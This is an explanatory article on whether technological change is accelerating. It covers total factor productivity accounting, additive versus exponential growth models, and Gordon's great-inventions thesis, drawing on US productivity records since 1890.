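# Measuring whether technological change is accelerating

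## What is being measured, and what would count as acceleration

Technological change is the invention, improvement and spread of ways of making and doing things. No one can measure its speed directly, so economists infer it from production statistics, historians count inventions, and other researchers time how long new goods take to reach most homes. Researchers using these methods have reached opposite conclusions about whether it is accelerating, often from the same twentieth-century American records.

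In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) cited a century of exponential growth in US output and output per worker as one sign that progress was speeding up. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years. The economist Robert Gordon examined the same century in a 2016 book and concluded that growth had peaked in the middle of it. In *Productivity and progress*, a review of that book, Modica (2017) summarizes its thesis that a few inventions of the 1870s, notably electrification and the internal combustion engine, drove about a hundred years of growth unmatched since. Others see little change in the pace of growth. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving writes of "120 years of steady growth" in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, estimated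 that US output per head grew by an average of 2.0% a year from 1891 to 2007.

Little of this is a quarrel about data. The writers follow different quantities between different dates, and they mean different things by "faster".

### Level, growth rate and acceleration

The level of technology is how much people can do with it at a given moment. Output per head is a rough measure of this. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten 2001) puts American output per head at about $765 just before the Revolution and $26,847 in 1997, both in 1992 dollars, a 35-fold rise. The growth rate is the percentage by which a level rises each year, and output per head grew by an average of 1.7% a year over those two centuries. Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate.

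Hulten's figures by decade show that output per head can keep rising while its growth slows. US output per head grew 3.4% a year in 1949–59, 2.7% in 1959–69, 2.3% in 1969–79, 1.7% in 1979–89 and 0.9% in 1989–97. Growth in the 1960s was fast by the standard of almost any earlier decade, but slower than in the 1950s. By 1997 output per head was higher than ever, but its growth rate since 1989 was the lowest since the decade of the Civil War.

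Kurzweil's essay blurs the line between growth and acceleration. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year, so an economy can grow exponentially for a century without accelerating at all. The yearly addition does get larger, and someone who counts additions may fairly call that speeding up, provided they name the scale. (Even the constant percentage is in dispute: Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that the yearly gains in US productivity do not scale with its level.)

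Kurzweil also made a claim that does qualify, which was that the growth rate was itself rising. He cited growth in output per hour of 1.6% a year until 1994, 2.4% after that and 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. The rise did not last. He had also suggested that the whole economy would soon be able to grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, found only two such years between 2002 and 2024. These were 2004 and 2021, and growth in 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic recession. In a 2024 book Kurzweil granted that productivity growth "as traditionally measured" had slowed since the 1990s, which he attributed largely to digital products whose value GDP leaves out.

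### Productivity and how economists calculate it

Labor productivity is output, adjusted for inflation, per hour worked. It can rise for reasons that have little to do with invention. A crew that swaps its shovels for an excavator digs more per hour, even if the excavator is a forty-year-old design. Economists call this *capital deepening*: the part of labor productivity growth that comes from giving each worker more capital. To strip it out they use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. The growth accounting formula is

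gA = gY − α·gK − (1 − α)·gL

where gA is the growth of TFP, gY, gK and gL are the growth rates of output, capital and hours worked, and α is the weight on capital.

The economist Robert Solow derived the formula in 1957 from a production function, Y = A·F(K, L), in which A multiplies what capital K and labor L produce together. Output growth is then the growth of A plus the growth of each input times its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. Nobody observes the elasticities, so Solow, as Hulten explains, assumed that each input earns the value of what one more unit of it would add to output. Each elasticity then equals that input's share of income, which statisticians can look up, and α is capital's share.

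Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital 4% and hours 1%, and capital earns 30% of income. Capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of the growth and labor for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth. Labor productivity grows 3 − 1 = 2%. Capital per hour grows 4 − 1 = 3%, so capital deepening contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points of labor productivity growth, and TFP contributes the other 1.1.

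The result depends on α. The sociologist Fred Block (2022), in *Technology and Productivity*, objects that Gordon held capital's share at 0.3 for a century, although labor's share of US income is now closer to 55% than to 70%. Raising α to 0.45 lowers TFP growth in the invented economy above from 1.1% to 0.65%, with the same output, machines and hours. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) avoids this problem by updating its weights every year.

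The bureau's own breakdown has an extra term for changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. According to the BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labor productivity in private nonfarm business grew 2.2% in 2025. Capital contributed 0.9 percentage points, the make-up of the workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8 (the parts do not add up to 2.2 because of rounding). Labor productivity had grown 3.0% in 2024, and most of the slowdown came from TFP, whose growth fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

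Labor productivity and TFP can also show different amounts of acceleration, as they have recently. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco briefing, Li (2026) reports that US labor productivity grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% in 2005–22, while TFP growth rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%. Most of the difference between the two increases comes from investment and from harder use of existing workers and machines, which together contributed 1.3 points of the recent labor productivity growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) links the gap to surging spending on AI technology and data centers, which has given workers better tools, though the broader efficiency gains that TFP is designed to capture have yet to appear.

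### What else ends up in TFP

Statisticians measure output, capital and labor. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the residual, the part of output growth that they cannot attribute to growth in capital and labor. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956.

Total factor productivity (TFP) includes some things that are technology only in a loose sense. Block describes how Japanese carmakers built more reliable cars with fewer hours of work by keeping few parts in stock, switching quickly between models and letting workers stop the assembly line to fix faults. This took decades of trial and error but no scientific breakthrough. Block concludes that any division of the gains among labor, capital and technology is arbitrary. That seems too strong for a measure meant to track total efficiency, but it is a fair warning against reading TFP as a measure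 of science and engineering.

Idle capacity is a simpler problem. A factory that drops from two shifts to one still has all its machines on the books. If output falls 2% in a slump while capital grows 1% and hours fall 1%, the formula with α = 0.3 gives TFP growth of −1.6%, even if technology hasn't changed. A utilization adjustment corrects for how hard firms are running their workers and machines, and it can change the sign of TFP growth. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* data, US TFP rose 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but fell 0.42% after the adjustment. The adjusted figure still reflects more than technology. *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (Kimball, Fernald and Basu, 2006) builds a measure that also corrects for economies of scale, imperfect competition and the effects of adding unlike industries together. The quarterly series uses that paper's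 utilization adjustment but, for lack of data, not its other corrections, so the small decline is poor evidence that technology got worse.

Average productivity can also rise when work moves between firms. Suppose two bakeries have the same equipment per worker and each accounts for half of the hours worked. One produces $40 of bread an hour and the other $60, so the average is $50. If a tenth of all hours moves from the weaker bakery to the stronger, the average rises to $52, a gain of 4%, even though neither has changed its methods. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, such shifts between industries were a modest part of labor productivity growth in 2024, according to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026). Industry-level figures like these don't capture shifts between firms in the same industry.

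Any error in measured output growth carries over in full to the residual, TFP growth. If statisticians overstate inflation by half a percentage point, they understate the growth of both real output and TFP by half a point. An overstatement that grows over time can hide a speedup, but a constant one lowers measured growth equally every year and so cannot create a speedup or a slowdown.

TFP also leaves some technology out. The OECD's *Productivity and economic growth* points out that better design can be embodied in a new machine, where it counts as capital, and the residual includes only the gains that arrive in other ways. One odd consequence, which Rosenberg and Stern (2012) describe in *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, is that the measured capital stock rises if a firm patents an idea and sells it at a premium inside its equipment, but statisticians record technical change if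 the same idea spreads free of charge in a competitive market. Reclassification has a similar effect. Block notes that once statisticians began to count software as capital, part of computers' contribution to TFP moved into capital.

### Counting inventions and timing their spread

Researchers can count inventions, using patents, scientific papers, or lists of major breakthroughs, instead of inferring technology from output. If technology were speeding up, the number of inventions of a given importance would rise from one decade to the next. For acceleration in the percentage sense, the number of new inventions each year would have to grow faster than the accumulated stock. But importance is hard to hold constant. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, explains that one patent may cover the microchip and another something with no economic impact,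 and that companies sometimes file heavily just to defend themselves. A patent boom may therefore reflect a change in legal strategy.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users. Researchers usually measure its speed by how many years a product takes to reach some large share of households, and acceleration would mean shorter times for each new generation of products. Block sees this pattern in the American record. Electricity took 40 years to reach 90% of households and radio took 27, while smartphones reached 80% within twelve years of the first iPhone. The thresholds differ, and Block grants that many recent products are cheaper than a car or a house's wiring. Speed of adoption is also a weak guide to importance. Few products have changed daily life more than cars, which went from 10% of households to 49% between 1915 and 1925 but didn't reach 90% until 1989.

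Productivity, invention counts and diffusion times need not agree, because they register an invention at different stages of its life. ITIF mentions the electric car, which inventors had working a century ago but which lost out to gasoline and has only recently regained some of the market. A count of inventions would include it early, while a diffusion curve would show it spreading very late. It raises TFP only to the extent that it lets the economy produce more from the same inputs, and a quieter, cleaner car may not do that.

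### Choosing the dates

Every growth rate is an average over a window between a start date and an end date. A claim of acceleration compares two windows, and reasonable choices of window can give opposite answers. Suppose a country's TFP grows 1% a year in the first decade, 3% in the second, 2% in the third, 1% in the fourth and 2% in the fifth. One analyst compares the last decade with the one before, sees growth double from 1% to 2%, and reports an acceleration. Another, who distrusts single decades, compares the last twenty years with the twenty before them, sees growth fall from 2.5% to 1.5%, and reports a slowdown.

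The recent American record has much the same shape. These are the BLS figures for private nonfarm business, in percent a year:

| | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labor productivity | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

On either measure, growth since 2019 is an acceleration compared with 2007–19 but a slowdown compared with 2000–07, and growth was slower in 2025 than in 2024. Similarly, in Li's periods, labor productivity growth of 2.5% since 2023 is above the 1.5% of 2005–22 but below the 3.3% of 1996–2004.

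Very short periods are close to useless for detecting technological acceleration. In the San Francisco Fed's data, labor productivity in US business grew at annual rates of 4.55%, 2.33%, 0.08% and 1.20% in the four quarters from mid-2025 to mid-2026. For the next quarter, the BLS reported 3.6% in the slightly narrower nonfarm business sector. Someone judging by single quarters could have seen a boom, a collapse and another boom within about a year. A rise in growth has to outlast swings of this size before it is much evidence about technology. Economists have statistical tests for this kind of lasting change in a series' average growth rate, which they call a structural break.

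## Percentage growth or yearly additions

Whether technological change appears to be accelerating can depend on whether growth is measured in yearly additions or percentages. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) sets US TFP in 1947 to 1 and calculates how much it rose each year. The average addition was 0.023 a year from 1947 to 1990 and 0.027 from 1991 to 2019, an increase of about a sixth. The same additions amount to percentage growth of about 1.6% a year in the earlier period and 1.1% in the later one, which is a slowdown.

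### Two models of growth

Since the 1950s most economists have assumed that TFP grows exponentially. Apart from random noise, its logarithm rises by a constant g each year:

log A(t+1) = log A(t) + g + noise

Under additive growth, TFP itself rises by a constant b:

A(t+1) = A(t) + b + noise

If growth is exponential, an economy that has become twice as productive should add twice as much productivity each year as it used to, whereas if growth is additive, it should add the same amount as before.

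Jones and colleagues describe the postwar American record with a rule that starts at 1 in 1947 and adds 0.025 every year. The table compares that rule with constant growth of 2.5% a year.

| | 1947 | 1967 | 1987 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, adding 0.025 a year | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Its growth rate, in percent | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| TFP, growing 2.5% a year | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.69 | 4.40 |

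Under the additive rule, percentage growth falls from 2.5% at first to 1.25% after 40 years and 1% after 60, because the same yearly addition is divided by a growing total. Growth in the United States did not slow when measured by yearly additions, but an economist who expects a constant percentage sees a slowdown and looks for its cause, as Gordon does when he points to the fading of the great inventions.

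Some slowdowns appear in yearly additions as well as in percentage growth. Philippon measures TFP in units of its 1947 American level. In these units, the average yearly addition fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan. He considers these declines larger than one would expect from the end of postwar catch-up.

Choosing a model also means taking a view on how inventions build on one another. A microscope helps chemists find new drugs, but Philippon argues that growth would be exponential only if the new molecules then helped people build better microscopes, and so on without end. He also imagines the American productivity boom of the 1930s arriving in the 1910s. Under the exponential model, TFP today would be 58% higher, because the early gain would have compounded ever since. Under the additive model, it would be about 10% higher.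 Philippon finds the larger figure implausible. His judgment rests on intuition, but the example does show how much the exponential model assumes.

### How long the curves take to separate

Over a few years, an exponential curve and a straight line are almost the same. Jones and colleagues estimate how long a researcher would have to wait to tell them apart. If TFP starts at 1 and grows by 2% in the first year, then after t years the exponential curve is at e^(0.02t) and the line is at 1 + 0.02t, a gap of roughly (0.02t)²/2. Suppose the noise in measured TFP has a standard deviation of 1% and the researcher wants a gap twice that size, 0.02. Then (0.02t)² must reach 0.04, which takes 10 years. If the noise grows along with TFP, it takes about 12 years.

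This wait is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. In a revised *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) concedes that the example is unrealistic because it treats the trend as known and fixed. The wait also gets longer as growth slows. The same formula gives 20 years at 1% growth a year, which is about the American rate since 2019.

### The forecasting tests

Because both models fit past data well, Philippon and his co-authors judge them by their forecasts. In the simplest test, they fit each model to American TFP from 1947 to 1983 and extend it to 2019. Under the 0.025 rule, TFP rises from 1 in 1947 to 1.9 in 1983. Another 36 years of the same additions would bring it to 2.8, while another 36 years at the same average percentage rate would bring it to 3.6. Actual TFP stayed close to the additive forecast and fell well short of the exponential one.

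The result from a single split could be luck, so Jones and colleagues also run a rolling test on American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out the war years 1942–1946. They let b and g drift over time and re-estimate them each year from the data up to then. Each model then produces a probability distribution for TFP ten years ahead, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Jones and colleagues add up the scores year by year and convert the difference between the totals into a weight for each model. The additive model's weight starts at 0.1, stays near there until about the 1970s, then climbs to nearly 1 and remains there apart from a short dip in the 2000s.

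Data from the early decades could not settle whether TFP growth was exponential or linear, partly because the yearly additions shifted upward around 1930. Taking TFP in 1890 as 1, Jones and colleagues estimate additions of about 0.02 a year before the shift and about 0.07 by 1950. Philippon tests for structural breaks in the American additions since 1890 and finds only this one. His best estimate of its date is 1933, though he would accept any date from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War. Neither model could have predicted the shift, and a line that bends upward looks much like an exponential curve for a while. Solow had data only from 1909 to 1949, and data from those years barely distinguish the two models. Jones and colleagues conclude that his exponential assumption was reasonable at the time.

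The result also holds outside the United States. Across 23 countries, Philippon finds that the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors are 30% to 60% larger on average, depending on the period and on how quickly the estimated trend responds to new data. In the 2026 paper's country results, the errors are 79% larger in the median country. The exponential model forecasts better only in Greece, although the paper's text names Ireland as the exception.

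Taiwan is the most striking case, with TFP close to a straight line through decades of very fast growth. But percentage growth in poor countries usually slows as they catch up with rich ones, whatever happens to technology at the frontier. A good additive fit in Taiwan or postwar Japan is therefore weak evidence about the pace of invention, and the American results matter more.

Jones and colleagues also find that professional forecasters' ten-year predictions, collected since 1992, match the additive model much better than the exponential one. This is limited evidence that forecasters expect additive growth. At 1% growth, the additive line and the exponential curve are only half a percent apart after ten years, so a forecaster who extended the recent low percentage rate would have made nearly the same predictions.

 

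### Trend or noise?

The most serious objection is that much of the additive model's advantage comes from how it treats noise. According to Philippon, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage growth in American TFP fell from 4.9% before the Second World War to 1.5% after it, while the standard deviation of the yearly additions barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.11. A model with shocks of constant absolute size fits this history automatically, but an exponential model with shocks of constant percentage size does not, so it scores badly even if its trend is right.

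In a rough calculation on American data since 1954, the observed path is about 50 times as probable under additive growth as under exponential growth if the noise in each model is constant. If the noise in both models can shrink over time, the ratio drops to about 1.6, which would raise a 50% prior probability of additive growth to only 61%.

The later papers largely answer this. Jones and colleagues let the size of the shocks change three times in each model, and the additive model still ends with a weight near 1. They also compare point forecasts, which ignore the predicted spread of outcomes, and find a typical ten-year error of 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one (with TFP in 1890 as 1). In the 2023 version, Philippon gives the exponential trend shocks of constant absolute size, and it still does worse than the additive trend at every horizon he tries beyond one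 year. The one-year exception helps reconcile the results, because the ratio of 1.6 also rests on predictions one year ahead, when the two trends barely differ.

Even so, a weight near 1 overstates the certainty. Ten-year forecasts made in successive years share nine of their ten years, so the summed score counts much of the same evidence repeatedly. Jones and colleagues cut the score to a quarter before converting it, mainly to allow for unusual shocks and for the likelihood that neither model is exactly right. They claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation, and acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upward more gently than an exponential.

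The additive model may also have forecast better by chance. Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential, with the same average rate and volatility as in the postwar United States. The additive model forecast better in a quarter of them. It did so by as much as in the real data in just under 2% of all the histories, and in 4% of those that happened to include a slowdown. These simulations hold the underlying growth rate constant, so they don't rule out the more familiar account in which growth was exponential and its rate then fell. Jones and colleagues test something closer to that account by allowing the exponential model two changes in its growth rate and the additive model only one change in its addition, and the additive model still does better.

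### Longer spans and other series

A single straight line does not fit the record over several centuries. Philippon uses British income per head to extend the record back to 1600, and has to add further upward breaks around 1650 and 1830. A series of straight lines with enough breaks can approximate almost any curve, so a fair comparison would allow the exponential model the same number. A rough fit to the British record with equal numbers of breaks strongly favors the exponential model, though the margin is too large to take literally. The 2026 paper's tests with equal numbers of breaks cover only the United States since 1890, so this part of the objection remains unanswered.

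The breaks look like acceleration on either scale. As a share of TFP at the time, the new yearly addition was 0.35% after 1650, 0.82% after 1830 and 3.3% after 1930. Philippon suggests that each year has a 0.5% to 1% chance of such a jump, in which a general purpose technology such as electricity makes later additions larger. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, an essay on the progress-history blog The Roots of Progress, finds the American evidence compelling but this explanation incomplete. A constant chance of a jump does not explain why jumps would become larger and more frequent, as very long-run growth seems to require, or why computers have not yet produced one. In a later 2026 version of the paper, Jones and colleagues make a narrower claim, calling American growth "conditionally additive".

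Whether growth looks additive also depends on the series. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Additive Growth* (2022) objects that GDP in rich countries looked exponential until recently, and that TFP may miss innovation embodied in new investment. But additive TFP growth does not imply additive GDP growth, because higher TFP also makes it worthwhile to install more capital. In Philippon's model, with capital's share at 0.3, labor productivity eventually rises about 2.7-fold when TFP doubles. If TFP grows additively, labor productivity's yearly additions therefore get larger while its percentage growth falls. Labor productivity also bears on the objection about investment because it includes the gains from new equipment, and the exponential model fitted to 1947–1983 overpredicts it too. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016) compared linear and exponential models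 of GDP per head in 18 rich economies from 1960 to 2013, and its results also cast doubt on exponential growth.

Philippon's American TFP series that is closest to a straight line includes gains from a better-educated workforce. When he removes those gains, the yearly additions shrink somewhat over time, though the decline is not statistically clear. The straight line may therefore be partly due to a rise in schooling that cannot be repeated.

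A finding of constant yearly additions also calls for caution because it depends on how the production function is written. Some economists have technology multiply labor alone instead of labor and capital together, which raises TFP to a fixed power if the capital share is constant. Steady percentage growth remains steady under that change, though at a different rate, but constant yearly additions do not stay constant. Even so, percentage growth has described postwar American TFP less well than yearly additions have.

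### Naming the scale

The yearly addition equals the growth rate times the level. As long as the level is rising, additions grow whenever the percentage rate rises, and the rate falls whenever additions shrink. The two measures give different results only when additions hold steady or grow but the percentage rate does not rise.

Recent American labor productivity falls in that range. Its percentage growth, as measured by the BLS, slowed between 2000–07 and 2019–25, but its yearly additions rose from about 2.9 points to 3.4, with the 2000 level set at 100. TFP slowed on both scales between the same periods, with additions falling from about 1.4 points a year to 1.2.

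Anyone who says that technology is accelerating has to say whether they mean percentage growth or yearly additions, whether the evidence is TFP or an AI system's test scores. A rise in the percentage rate is the stronger claim because it implies larger yearly additions, but the additions can also grow while the percentage rate falls.

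## The great inventions thesis and the record of productivity since 1890

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon estimates that the percentage growth rate of US TFP was four times as high between 1920 and 1970 as between 1890 and 1920, and three times as high as between 1970 and 2014. He attributes the rapid growth from 1920 to 1970 to the "great inventions" of the late nineteenth century, and doubts that anything now in sight will match them. The evidence for his growth estimates is much stronger than the evidence for his explanation or his forecast.

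### How the great inventions raised growth, and why it stopped

The list of great inventions in Gordon's *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018) begins with electricity, which brought electric light, elevators, household appliances and air conditioning. The internal combustion engine brought cars, trucks and aircraft. Gordon also lists communication and entertainment, from the telephone to television; chemicals, plastics and antibiotics; and running water and sewers. Each cluster includes later inventions that built on the original breakthrough, so Gordon counts supermarkets and interstate highways under the internal combustion engine.

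Many of the gains could happen only once. Americans moved from the country to the city, got running water instead of carrying it in buckets, and went from rooms that were too hot or too cold to an even temperature all year. Travel sped up from the pace of horses and sailing ships in 1820 to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958. Gordon makes a similar point about schooling, since rising high school completion can't add to growth once everyone graduates. Americans' average years of education rose from 7.6 in 1915 to 12.5 in 1980, but only to 14.0 by 2016.

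This argument explains why any particular wave of growth must end, but not why another shouldn't follow. Most growth theory assumes that new ideas keep coming fast enough to sustain steady growth. Gordon acknowledges in *The end of economic growth*, an essay for Prospect, that his idea of a single "special century" conflicts with this assumption.

The inventions date mostly from the decades after 1870, but the fast growth came after 1920, because they took time to spread and firms took time to reorganize around them. Electric motors are the standard example. According to Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, giving each machine its own motor let factories use lighter, single-story buildings, arrange machines more freely and move materials more easily, all of which saved capital. Manufacturers were still installing such motors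 quickly in the 1920s, when their total horsepower grew 6.2% a year. Some of the later inventions in each cluster, such as the jet airliner, did not arrive until the 1950s.

In Gordon's view, computing changed a narrower part of life. Offices began to change with mainframes in the 1960s and changed faster with personal computers after 1980. Spreadsheets replaced mechanical calculators, authors typed their own drafts, and electronic catalogs replaced card drawers and printed books of car parts. By 2006 firms had largely finished this conversion, and a burst of productivity growth that had begun in 1996 ended. Computers did much less for industries that make or move physical things, such as construction, mining and transportation, or for schools and hospitals. Gordon concedes that the timing is poorly understood. The effect came in a single decade in the United States but was more spread out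 in Western Europe and East Asia.

The number of US patents issued rose by 24.2% between 1996 and 2006 and by 27.9% between 2006 and 2016, but labor productivity growth fell from 2.38% a year to 0.93% between the two decades. Gordon concludes that recent inventions do less for productivity than earlier ones did. He argues that major new ideas take more researchers to find and that many current inventions save little labor. For instance, solar panels and wind turbines reduce the work of generating electricity but not the work of distributing it or repairing the lines.

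Gordon's argument is partly circular, because he infers the weak effect of recent inventions largely from slow productivity growth and then uses that weak effect to explain the slow growth. He does try to rule out other causes. Net investment fell from 3.45% of the business capital stock a year in 1950–86 to 1.50% in 2010–15, but he argues that firms invested less partly because the economy was growing more slowly. He also rejects the suggestion that statisticians have missed the recent gains, because they missed larger ones in the age of the great inventions.

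### Gordon's growth rates

These estimates of US TFP growth come from Gordon's book. The second row shows them as yearly additions, with TFP in 1920 set at 100.

| | 1890–1920 | 1920–70 | 1970–94 | 1994–2004 | 2004–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, percent a year | 0.46 | 1.89 | 0.57 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Average yearly addition | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The choice of periods matters, but growth was fastest in 1920–70 by a wide margin. Yearly additions also fell in Gordon's figures, from an average of 3.1 points in 1920–70 to 1.9 points in 1970–2014, whereas postwar additions held roughly steady in the TFP series that Philippon used. But the additions of 1994–2004, the decade of the computer boom, were as large as the average for 1920–70.

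The additions are less reliable than the percentages because they require chaining together levels over more than a century. The productivity chapter of *Historical Statistics of the United States* (2006) warns that joining series with different base years at their endpoints is risky, but comparing their growth rates between periods is reasonable.

In *Finance & Development* (2016), the IMF's magazine, Gordon also reports that labor productivity grew 1.50% a year in 1890–1920, 2.82% in 1920–70 and 1.62% in 1970–2014. Subtracting TFP growth of 0.46%, 1.89% and 0.64% leaves 1.04, 0.93 and 0.98 points for education and capital deepening combined. That contribution hardly changed in more than a century, so nearly all of the wave is in TFP. Since TFP is a residual, the wave's estimated size depends on how well economists can measure workers' skills and equipment before 1948, when the BLS series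 begins.

### How much the great inventions contributed

For those decades, most researchers have relied on productivity estimates that the economist John Kendrick published in 1961. Bakker and colleagues rebuilt the estimates for 1899–1941, covering 38 industries. They added hard-to-measure industries such as construction, finance, and wholesale and retail trade, which raised coverage from 54% to 78% of the private economy.

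Bakker and colleagues' most important change was in how they measured labor. Kendrick allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations and industries, but not for rising education within an occupation. This was a serious omission for a period in which high school enrollment among 14- to 17-year-olds rose from 11% to 68%. Bakker and colleagues sorted the workers in each industry by sex, age and education, and weighted each group by its average wage in 1940. Earlier censuses didn't record years of schooling, so they estimated schooling for those years from the 1940 census. They found that the quality of labor improved by 0.8% a year, compared with Kendrick's estimate of 0.3%.

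Labor earns about 70% of income, so the extra half point lowers TFP growth by roughly a third of a point. That accounts for most of the difference between Kendrick's estimate of 1.7% a year and the new estimate of 1.3%. TFP growth still accounts for 60% of the growth in labor productivity, but Solow's estimate was seven-eighths.

Bakker and colleagues then calculated how much each industry contributed to the 1.3%. An industry's contribution is its own TFP growth multiplied by its share of the economy's value added, which is the value of its output minus that of the materials and services it buys. TFP grew 4.7% a year in transport equipment manufacturing, but the industry produced only 1.6% of value added, so it contributed 0.08 percentage points. In wholesale and retail trade, TFP grew only 1.6% a year, but the industry produced 14% of value added and contributed 0.22 percentage points, the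 most of any industry, followed by railroads and farming.

The industries in Gordon's clusters contributed 0.49 percentage points, or 38%, of all TFP growth in 1899–1941. Their share rose from 29% in the first decade to 45% in 1929–41. Nearly half of the 38% comes from wholesale and retail trade, which Bakker and colleagues include because Gordon counts supermarkets among the results of the combustion engine. Without wholesale and retail trade, the share is 21%.

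These accounts can understate an invention's importance if other industries benefit without paying for it, an effect economists call a spillover. To estimate spillovers, Bakker and colleagues tested whether TFP growth rose more in manufacturing industries that added more electric motor power per hour of work. It did in the 1920s but not in the 1930s. For the 1930s, they found a weaker relation using a broader measure of equipment based on the great inventions, but that relation disappeared when they added industries outside manufacturing. Including the estimated spillovers raises the great inventions' share to 50% in the 1920s and about 55% in the 1930s. These figures are rough because each manufacturing estimate rests on only 19 industries.

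Bakker and colleagues conclude that the great inventions did not dominate TFP growth. In the published version, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (2019), they call the inventions important but less dominant than those of the British industrial revolution. This weakens Gordon's thesis less than it may seem to. The industries in his clusters produced 38% of TFP growth from 23% of value added. The gains recorded under farming came partly from engines, pesticides and artificial fertilizer. The study also ends in 1941, almost thirty years before the end of the period of fast growth that Gordon describes.

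The comparison with computing is harder to reconcile with Gordon's thesis. Bakker and colleagues cite an estimate that the industries producing information and communication technology contributed 0.43 points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm economy between 1974 and 2012. That is close to the great inventions' 0.49 points, and well above the 0.27 points that remain without wholesale and retail trade. The rest of the economy differed more, contributing 0.80 points a year in the earlier period and 0.36 in the later one.

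Gordon could reply that this is what he means by narrowness, since computers, unlike electricity and engines, did not improve industries of every kind. Bakker and colleagues prefer to explain the broad growth before 1941 by American conditions such as an educated workforce, heavy spending on research, and competition that drove out weak producers. Between 1921 and 1940, for example, General Motors raised its share of the car market from 12% to 48%, while Ford's fell from 56% to 19%.

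Britain is a useful test because its firms could draw on much the same inventions. British TFP grew only about 0.7% a year in 1924–37, compared with 1.8% in the United States in 1919–41. The true gap was probably larger, because only the British figure includes gains from better-qualified workers. Fast growth evidently depended on how well a country used the great inventions, as well as on access to them. TFP growth could therefore slow because firms use new technology less well or because inventions are weaker.

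### Were the 1930s the most progressive decade?

Bakker and colleagues designed their estimates for 1929–41 to match the BLS's postwar methods. Together the two sources give the following rates of TFP growth for the private economy, in percent a year:

| Period | TFP growth |
|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.93 |
| 1909–19 | 0.64 |
| 1919–29 | 1.63 |
| 1929–41 | 1.86 |
| 1948–60 | 1.98 |
| 1960–73 | 2.21 |
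| 1973–89 | 0.48 |
| 1989–2000 | 0.97 |
| 2000–07 | 1.44 |

This record confirms Gordon's main finding, but the speedup begins less abruptly. Growth averaged about 0.8% a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century, compared with his 0.46% for 1890–1920, and then rose in every period shown until 1973. If acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate, these decades are the best American example on record. Growth was still rising near the end of 1920–70, which Gordon's average of 1.89% for the whole period does not show.

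The economic historian Alexander Field had made a different claim in 2003, that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century. Output per hour can rise quickly even when millions are out of work, as they were during the Great Depression. Railroads, for example, raised their TFP partly by closing little-used track, and trucks nearly tripled their share of freight between cities.

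Field's result depended on the end date. Kendrick had measured TFP growth from 1929 to 1937, when the recovery was still incomplete and idle factories were holding TFP down. Field used the same data but ended in 1941, when unemployment was below 10% for the first time since 1929. Bakker and colleagues agree that 1941 is the better choice. But Kendrick's data still contain his low estimate of labor quality. They give TFP growth of 2.27% a year in the private economy for 1929–41. With better measures of labor and capital, the rate is 1.86%, lower than in both postwar periods up to 1973.

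In later work, Field argued that even 1941 was too early an endpoint for comparison with 1929, because the economy still had more slack. He estimated that each additional percentage point of unemployment lowered TFP by about 0.92%. Unemployment was 9.9% in 1941 and 3.8% in 1948, a gap of 6.1 points, so TFP in 1941 would have been 5.6% higher at the 1948 unemployment rate. Spread over the twelve years from 1929 to 1941, that adds 0.47 percentage points to annual TFP growth.

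Bakker and colleagues object that this unemployment rate counts people working in government relief programs as unemployed. Without them, the 1941 rate was 6.0%, and the correction shrinks to 0.17 points a year. They doubt that even this correction is warranted, since hourly pay in manufacturing rose 10.6% in 1941 and consumer prices rose 5%, neither of which suggests much slack in the economy.

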